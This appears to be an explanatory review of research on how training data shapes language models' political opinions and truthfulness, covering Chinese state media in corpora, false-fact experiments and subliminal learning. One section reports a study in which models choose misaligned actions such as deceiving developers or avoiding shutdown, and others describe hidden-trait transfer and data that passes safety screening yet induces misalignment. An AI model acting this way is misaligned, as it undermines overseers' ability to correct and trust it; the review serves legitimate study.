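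A more serious problem is that a model can get a high correlation just by leaning left. Suppose a model scored exactly 1 on the first four policies in the stance table and −1 on the last four. Its scores would contain no information about how RefinedWeb's balance of opinion varies between migration and the environment, yet they would correlate with RefinedWeb's scores at 0.91, slightly higher than the result for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the models and the corpora lean the same way overall, but weak evidence that the models reproduce the balance of opinion on each issue.

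### Would another corpus match just as well?

If a model gets its opinions from its own corpus, it should resemble that corpus more than others. Ceron and colleagues don't report how well each model matches the other models' corpora, but they do report that the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997.

Those figures limit what a comparison could find. If a model correlates with one corpus at *a*, and that corpus correlates with a second at *b*, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

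*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

For Falcon 2, *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.997, so its correlation with The Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. It therefore matches a corpus it never trained on about as well as it matches its own. The result would be the same if Falcon 2 had learned its opinions from RefinedWeb, or if all web text and all language models leaned left for some other shared reason.

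*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares models with several corpora, using 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had put each question to at least 1,500 Americans, so the researchers could also compare the models with public opinion.

They searched five corpora for documents that contained keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. In Dolma, they kept between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported an opinion about the case. On 60 documents, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of a human annotator. Finally, the researchers asked eight models the questions and collected 30 answers to each question from each model.

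OLMo's two versions were the only models known to have trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with, Dolma. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 questions, the 95% interval for the higher figure is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. These correlations are lower than those Ceron and colleagues found, but they are more informative because they come from four times as many questions and the corpora differ more on those questions. C4 and The Pile resembled the other three corpora less closely in this study.

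Xu and colleagues also used a Williams test, which checks whether one correlation is significantly higher than another when both involve the same model. Both OLMo versions correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with the surveyed Democrats, Republicans or public as a whole. Llama 3 70B's correlation with a corpus similar to its own (0.53) was not significantly higher than its correlation with Democrats (0.48).

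But six of the eight models, not only OLMo, correlated significantly with Dolma, and also with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. The study therefore can't show that OLMo's opinions came from Dolma in particular. The six included GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data are undisclosed but may well include similar web text. Of the other two, T0 matched C4, the closest public version of its training data, more closely than the other corpora, but not significantly. The multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora that the researchers tested for a link to its training, perhaps because much of its text wasn't in English.

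Using Llama 3 70B as the judge may also have raised some correlations. If its political leanings affected its ratings of the documents, the corpora would seem to agree with Llama and similar models. Human raters could check this by rating a larger sample, especially on the questions where Llama leans most strongly.

### Do the opinions come from pretraining or post-training?

Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, which mostly strengthened its opinions. This suggests that pretraining matters, but opinions are hard to measure in a base model (one without post-training) because it continues text and often doesn't follow instructions.

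*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which all 1,222 answers an OLMo base model gave to a political questionnaire were "no". A test with equal numbers of opposite statements would cancel out this tendency. In the test by Ceron and colleagues, only two of the six versions of each statement reverse its meaning, so it would cancel out only partly.

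Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that at least one kind of political bias, favouritism between countries, comes from post-training. They tested seven base models and the post-trained version of each. In one scenario, a country shoots down another country's military plane that has entered its airspace, and the model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' names and also asked which acted less justifiably, so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't look like a preference for a country.

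Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most in post-training. Its score rose from −0.15 to 2.91, where 0 means no preference. The scores are logarithms of odds, so 2.91 means the post-trained model favoured China by about 18 to 1 (e^2.91). According to Bladon and Bent, the base model had learned mainly from Chinese text, so if the corpus alone determined the preference, it should have appeared before post-training.

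The wider pattern is less certain. After post-training, the three Western models moved away from China and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

These results are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues. A corpus may contain arguments for both countries, and post-training may determine which ones the model gives when someone asks for an opinion. Pretraining could still have more influence on views about welfare or the environment, especially if the developer doesn't try to change them.

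A model's measured political views also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's score on this popular political quiz. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found that larger models leaned further left and that the language of the prompt affected the answers. Since a model's training data are the same whichever language the user writes in, no single corpus-wide score could predict its differing answers in each language.

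Experiments that add or remove political text can directly test whether changing a corpus changes a model's opinions, which even a perfect correlation couldn't show.

### What left and right leave out

Under the three labels, centrist views count as neutral. Deleting every centrist article from a corpus would therefore leave the left-to-right ratio and the effective number of sides unchanged, even though the corpus would lose a whole range of opinion. A fourth label for centrist political text would help, but Ceron and colleagues argue that even experts find it hard to distinguish such text consistently from non-political text.

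A single axis is also poorly suited to mixed views. Someone who wants generous pensions and strict border controls is left-wing on pensions and right-wing on borders. Ceron and colleagues excluded documents with mixed positions when they tested the classifier on Dolma, so the classifier's labels for such documents are hard to interpret. The eight stance scores avoid this problem because they can show that a document supports one left-leaning policy and opposes another.

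Religious views are especially easy to misclassify. In Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and The Pile, Christianity was among the 20 most common topics in right-leaning documents but not in left-leaning ones. The classifier's prompt lists "traditional values" as a sign of right-leaning text, so it might label a sermon about marriage right-leaning even if the sermon never mentioned government. It might also label a church's appeal to help refugees left-leaning. A curator couldn't learn from either label whether the corpus contains a fair range of Christian, Muslim, Hindu or secular views.

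The labels also work poorly for politics outside the United States. The prompt defines left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative, but the corpora contain plenty of text about foreign politics. One common topic has keywords such as "Modi" and "BJP", the names of India's prime minister and his party. An article that supports both Hindu nationalism and subsidies for poor farmers has no obvious place on an American scale. Support for public healthcare counts as left-leaning in the stance scores, although many European conservatives also support it.

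Ceron and colleagues studied only English text and recommended extending the work to other languages and non-Western politics. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, and concluded that researchers need to measure political bias separately for each language and context. On American government and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted its bias better than the language of the prompt did. A measure that works for American elections may therefore miss the main disagreements in another country, even if its questions are translated.

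### Should a corpus be politically balanced?

Ceron and colleagues want developers to disclose the political composition of a corpus so that others can judge it. They don't recommend including equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. They argue that true neutrality is impossible, and that giving every opinion equal space could mean promoting views that violate human rights, such as Nazism.

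Many users want neutral answers. In an article for Stanford's business school, Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the resulting answers. This is a good argument for balanced answers, but it doesn't show that the training corpus has to be balanced, since the prompts changed the answers without changing the corpus.

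In the press release *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), PSG Consulting and the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good argue that aiming for balance will create false equivalence. They also say, based on a study of 153 American outlets, that crawler restrictions push the available news towards conservative sites. That study measured which sites crawlers may visit, so it doesn't contradict the finding that existing corpora contain more left-leaning documents.

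False equivalence is mainly a danger on factual questions. It is harder to decide what balance of views a corpus should have on questions about values. In the survey that Xu and colleagues used, 83% of Americans, and 75% of Republicans, agreed with the Supreme Court's decision that employers can't fire people for being gay. A corpus split evenly on that question would give opponents about three times their share of the public. On whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, the public was split 54 to 46, so an even split would be close to public opinion.

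Public opinion isn't an obviously correct target either. A corpus matched to it would give little space to new or unpopular ideas, some of which later win wide support, and the developer would have to choose which country's public to represent. A developer could instead try to include the best arguments for each major position, whatever its popularity. The developer would then need to measure how well the corpus explains each view, which can't be done by counting left- and right-leaning documents.

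## Does changing the viewpoints in a corpus change a model's opinions?

Ceron and colleagues found that models and their corpora lean the same way politically. To find out whether the corpus causes the model's opinions, researchers have to change the corpus and see whether the model's answers change.

The ideal experiment would train several large models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the viewpoints they contain, give every model the same post-training, and compare their opinions. It would also repeat each run, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Such experiments are rare because they are expensive. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 hours on high-end GPUs and was trained on less than a tenth as much text as Olmo 3.

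Most researchers instead use continued pretraining, where a finished model is trained further on added documents. This takes far less compute, but the model trains on the added text last, and text from late in training probably has more influence.

Feng, Park and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then gave each version the Political Compass quiz. The models' scores generally moved towards the leaning of the added text, though often only modestly. The versions also made different mistakes when they classified hate speech and misinformation.

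### Chinese state media in a training corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, July 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one set of viewpoints from its source to a corpus and then to models. They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that, according to their earlier research, followed scripts from China's central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

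They then searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Two documents matched if their five-word runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. For documents of equal length in which no run occurs twice, this means sharing at least a fifth of their runs. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

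About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. The paper reports that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Applying the same text matching to Wikipedia articles is a fairer comparison and gives a ratio of about 12.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news domain. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with the state's articles, often standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet.

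A filter based on site ratings would therefore do little to reduce the share of matching documents. Known government and news domains supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, and removing all of those documents would lower the share only from 1.64% to about 1.56% (1.64 × 0.878 / 0.9236).

The corpora behind commercial models are secret, so Waight and colleagues tested those models indirectly. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

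The models had probably seen the official phrases during training, since these phrases don't appear to be easier to guess than ordinary text. In a sample of CulturaX, 6% of the openings from state media had only one possible ending, compared with 44% of the openings from ordinary web pages. The models could, however, have seen the phrases on ordinary web pages instead of in the original articles.

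### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One trained on scripted news.
- One trained on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics and dates.
- One trained on a random sample of other Chinese pages from CulturaX.

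All three versions then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. If the added text had no effect, about half the answers would be judged more favourable.

After the model was trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, its new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. With 144 questions, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 7 percentage points. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens of scripted news.

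All three kinds of text, even the random web pages, made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had the largest effect, and since the unscripted news covered similar topics, the way the scripts present events seems to matter too. The matching used broad categories, such as business and finance, so the two sets of articles could still differ somewhat in subject.

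The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. Some changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described China's system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters and therefore some tokens with Chinese. The effect on answers in English was smaller.

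Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They trained the model on the scripted news last, whereas in commercial training it would normally be scattered through a huge corpus. They also used LoRA, which saves computation by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and learning a small correction to each table of parameters. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, whose width is called the rank. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a correction of rank 32 has 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. The results were similar with rank 8 and with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers did not try training all the parameters.

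### Do commercial models show the same pattern?

If Chinese state media has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nobody could tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

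With language models as judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for 952 questions that real people asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers replicated the comparison with the newest models available when the paper came out.

State media is one possible explanation. Another, which the paper considers, is that people writing in Chinese are more favourable to China even without the state's influence. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese, or a model may infer a user's nationality from the language and give answers the user is likely to favour.

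A developer's decisions can also affect a model's opinions more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the prompts, in both English and Chinese.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They put 4,941 questions about these countries, their leaders and their institutions to four models, in both the national language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

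The link with press freedom mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so the models aren't simply more positive in some languages. The amount of training text doesn't obviously explain the link either, since the group with the least press freedom includes India, Pakistan, Vietnam and Türkiye, whose languages have many speakers, while the freest group includes Estonia and Lithuania, whose languages have few.

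This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Competition between news outlets may also create demand for negative news, which would make text from freer countries more critical even if governments elsewhere scripted nothing.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together. Their argument seems reasonable as an account of the effect's direction. The effect's size in commercial models is unknown, because nobody outside the companies can remove the text from state-controlled media from those models' corpora and retrain them.

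The experiment also tested only one form of media control, the text that a government adds. Governments censor criticism too, and counting the documents in a corpus can't show how many are missing.

### Two encyclopedias on the same subjects

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, controlled for subject matter more tightly. They found 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They then fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. (Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small dataset.)

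The researchers measured how often a model accepted the arguments of simulated users with different political outlooks over five rounds of debate, rather than asking the model for its opinions. Users on the left and right sometimes defended the same position for different reasons. For example, a user on the left might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, while a user on the right might oppose it because it would give the state too much power.

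Before the fine-tuning, models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. Training on Grokipedia reversed this preference. Because both copies trained on articles about the same subjects, the cause must be how the articles treat those subjects. Political slant may not be the only cause, since the two encyclopedias may also differ in style, length and choice of facts. The result also doesn't show how much either encyclopedia would influence a model if it were a small part of the pretraining corpus.

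### Changing attitudes from the start of training

Tice and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment, although they varied attitudes to AI instead of political views. They wanted to know whether a model that reads about AI systems behaving badly learns to behave that way itself. They compared four models, all trained on text from DCLM and a smaller set of higher-quality sources:

- A baseline model trained on the text as it was.
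- A model trained after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, which was about 9% of the documents.
- A model with added documents in which AI systems act badly, making up about 1% of its training text.
- A model with the same amount of added text in which AI systems face similar temptations and act well.

Language models wrote the added documents, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The researchers then gave the trained models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not in the other 1,503.

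| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, and it extended to situations they didn't cover. The negative documents had a small effect on the situations they covered and none on the others. Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect guessing.

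These results suggest that the amount of text on a subject is a poor guide to its influence. Adding 1% of positive documents changed the model's choices much more than removing 9% of the corpus. But the added documents closely resembled the test, and most of the removed ones probably didn't describe an AI making a difficult choice.

Adding positive documents only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, and it took about a tenth as much of this text. After post-training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on positive documents throughout.

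Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Political opinions may also be harder to change this way. A document about how an AI assistant behaves describes the role the model will play, while an article about taxes expresses just one of many conflicting views.

A few teams have trained models from scratch on old text, which contains the attitudes of its period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from library books. They tested its general abilities and its knowledge of events before and after 1913, but not its opinions.

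*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave the smaller of two models a period phrase about "the Jewish question", it continued with an antisemitic stereotype. The larger model continued a neutral opening from a news report with a birth notice. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on prejudice is thin. Old corpora also differ from modern ones in size, subject and style as well as attitudes, so these models can't show the effect of attitudes alone.

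### How much survives post-training?

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The gap fell from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 afterwards, so roughly 70% of it remained. This figure is approximate because the prompts before and after post-training were different.

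The effect of the negative documents did not last. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, the opposite of what one would predict from the corpus alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

In the experiment on Chinese news, the effect was weaker when the post-training was in the same language as the questions. Waight and colleagues translated their 6,706 English training instructions into Chinese and repeated the test. The added news still made the answers more favourable to China's government, but by less than it had with the English instructions. Commercial developers use much more post-training data, so experiments that follow continued pretraining with a little English tuning may exaggerate the effect of a corpus on a finished model.

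Some evidence suggests that political leanings come mostly from post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale derived from surveys of American voters. It concludes that post-training introduces or greatly strengthens the models' partisan leanings. By contrast, Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already had much the same leanings before post-training. Both findings could be right for the models studied, because developers use different post-training data.

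Post-training may also hide a leaning without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity in politically meaningful directions made the base version's text partisan, while the post-trained version still wrote balanced text. The paper argues that the partisan structure remains inside the post-trained model, partly because an internal partisan score moved by the same amount in both versions. But the paper also explains that this movement depends only on the direction of the push, not on what the model writes, so the equal movement follows from the arithmetic and is weak evidence about what survived post-training.

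### When the visible content is misleading

All these experiments changed text in ways that a reader could see, but a model can also pick up a preference from text that doesn't seem to express it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning. For example, they told one model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers, it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Measuring the opinions expressed in this training data would not have revealed the preference.

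The effect also occurs with paraphrased text, not just numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that had been given a favourite animal wrote paraphrases, and training another model on them made it more likely to choose that animal, even when the text contradicted the preference. For dolphins, the increase was 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and 18.1 points with contradictory text. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that methods that trace a behaviour to particular training examples can't reliably filter out such data.

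But subliminal learning seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on the rank of the LoRA correction and disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions before a question. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standard instructions as in training, but in 12.9% with none. Before the training, it mentioned them in 8.9%.

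Most of the evidence also comes from experiments on two copies of the same model. Subliminal learning is therefore a small concern when the training data is web pages written by millions of people, and a larger one when a developer trains a model on text from an earlier version of it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

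Other recent work also shows the limits of judging data by its content. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmful data with little effect by itself can have a strong effect once clean data is added. An average of separate document scores can't detect an effect that depends on the combination of documents.

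## Does a more accurate corpus make a more truthful model?

Researchers can study facts more cleanly than opinions because a factual question has a right answer. The simplest hypothesis is that models copy the proportions in their training data, so if 30% of the statements about a question are false, the model gives a false answer about 30% of the time. This roughly holds in one artificial setting, but in general the result also depends on whether the false statements agree with one another, on their style, and on how the user asks the question.

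### Raising the share of false text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible false claim, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The added training text stated either the fact or the false claim, in styles ranging from encyclopedia articles to forum posts.

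When 10% of the added text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to 55–64% when 90% or more was. (The paper's abstract instead gives over 55% for half-false text, which contradicts its results section.) About 30% of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, roughly 10% were false when 10% of the text was false, and 43% when half of it was, so the share of false answers was close to the share of false text.

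Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, mostly didn't change significantly, so a general test of truthfulness would probably have missed the damage. But the added text covered only these facts, and the models were trained on it last. False statements about any one fact are a tiny part of a real corpus.

### Medical claims in real corpora

Medical falsehoods are a concern because they could harm patients. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) added false medical claims to training data and found that the resulting models were vulnerable to them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) instead measures the false claims that corpora already contain.

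They searched Dolma, C4 and a third corpus, RedPajama, for keywords from 12 disputed claims, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim, GPT-4o judged up to 100 documents in which the keywords appeared close together. The table gives some of the results for Dolma. The percentages leave out documents that took no side.

| Claim | Documents supporting it | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy is effective for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
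| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Chelation therapy treats cancer | 20% | 780 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

These figures predicted the models' answers poorly. The models' tendency to endorse a claim had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the claim's share of support and −0.20 with its number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, either correlation could be due to chance. Still, none of the three models with open corpora denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares of support.

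When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models supported it in 10% of their answers. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"), they supported it in 31%. The training corpora were the same in both cases, so measuring them could not have predicted the difference.

Corpus counts were much better at predicting what models had learned. The same study tested OLMo on 147 meanings of medical abbreviations, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with how often each meaning appeared alongside its abbreviation in Dolma. A model is unlikely to learn something that its corpus hardly mentions. But if the corpus contains both a true claim and a false one that contradicts it, document counts aren't enough to predict which one the model will repeat.

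If the share of documents supporting a false claim matters more than their number, developers could reduce false answers by adding refutations as well as removing falsehoods. On these estimates, Dolma has about 102,000 documents that reject the link between vaccines and autism (46,000 × 0.69 / 0.31). A filter that removed every page mentioning the claim would also remove these refutations.

### Random errors and consistent errors

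In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether the structure of errors matters when their number stays the same. For the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in the other all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

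Krestnikov measured the models' preference for the correct solution as

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a complete solution. The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for the problem, which for random errors was 12 on average.

A model that only copies the frequencies in its corpus scores exactly 50%. It gives the correct solution half the probability because half the solutions in the corpus were correct. If it can't predict which of 12 errors will appear, it spreads the other half over all of them, at about 4.2% each. These 12 probabilities add up to half, so the score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5). It would be the same with any number of possible errors.

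| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model favoured the correct solutions, and only when the errors were random. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they favoured incorrect solutions, because very small models give some probability to solutions that weren't in their training data. On a similar corpus with no errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1%, while the model with 86 million scored 99.7%.

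Scores against the false rule were just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and models assign higher probability to shorter text. When all the solutions to a problem had the same length, the largest model scored 49.3%.

The difference also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. The largest model got 52.8% of problems right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones, although half of the solutions in each corpus were false.

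Further tests varied the proportion of errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would score 20%, but the largest model scored 36.1%. When 80% of the solutions followed one false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. The two figures use different measures, but both corpora were 80% false, and correct solutions exceeded their 20% share only when the errors were random.

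Models trained on ordinary text also did not favor accurate text over consistent errors. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had every name replaced according to a fixed scheme, such as "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons.

### Why pairwise tests exaggerate the preference for truth

Most earlier studies compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. This is misleading if many wrong answers are possible. In the example with 12 possible errors, a model that only copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 4.2%. The correct solution wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model is just as likely to produce an error.

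Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the error in the corpus. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution held 77.6% of the probability and won 87.4% of the comparisons. These figures are 27.6 and 37.4 points above chance, but the full share is only 9.0 points above chance, so the pairwise tests overstate the preference by a factor of three to four.

The paper's original explanation, compression, also failed because of this problem. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and one rule takes less information to store than thousands of unrelated errors. But a consistent false rule can be as compact as the true one, in which case compression would not favor the truth. On this theory, models should reject complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones.

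Two experiments at first seemed to confirm the theory. In one, each wrong solution followed a false rule chosen at random from several. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the full share stayed at 48%. In the other, a false rule for multiplication added a number from a table. When the table grew from one number to 64, pairwise accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while the full share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Pairwise accuracy had risen because the models spread their probability over more possible errors, and Krestnikov withdrew the theory.

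The second experiment also produced an exception to the main finding. With one number in the table, the false rule is completely consistent, yet the figure for correct solutions was still 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

The predictability of the errors seems to matter more than their complexity. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55–57% when the errors were random, about 50% when they followed one false rule, and 43–45% when the model could predict from a digit in the problem which of about ten errors would appear. In the last case, the correct solution still ranked above the specific error that the corpus used, so the low share may reflect general uncertainty rather than a preference for falsehood.

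These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and the clearest results come from mathematics. The full share is hard to calculate for ordinary text, where a single name could have thousands of wrong replacements. But if the pattern holds more widely, 1,000 web pages that each give a different wrong date for a battle would do less harm than 1,000 pages that give the same wrong date. The rate of false statements would be the same in both cases, so researchers who estimate it should also report how often each false claim recurs.

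### From answers to decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a false answer leads to a false decision. They took two copies of each of eight models and gave them training text that differed only in the capitals it listed for certain countries. One copy was trained on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other on 1,000 true ones.

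They then tested the models directly in two ways. They checked whether each model gave a higher score to the true or the false capital, and they had each model play a guessing game. The game uses a board of eight cities, including both capitals, which the model can't see. The model answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program picks the city that best fits the answers. For any two cities, the right answers differ on four of the seven questions, so the program can correct one mistake.

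The table gives averages over five runs. The direct results are for the copies trained on false statements.

| Model | False capital preferred directly | False city picked after true / false training | Correct city picked after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
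| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% / 6.8% | 84.7% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but training on false data raised the rate of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

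Part of this gap comes from the form of the question. When a yes-or-no question separated the two capitals, the smallest model's answer favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards. The rules of the game reduce the effect further, because the false city normally beats the true one only if at least three of the four separating answers favour it. If those answers were independent, this would happen on 21% of boards (4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴), which is almost exactly the observed rate. A decision based on a single answer would therefore be wrong more often than the result of the game.

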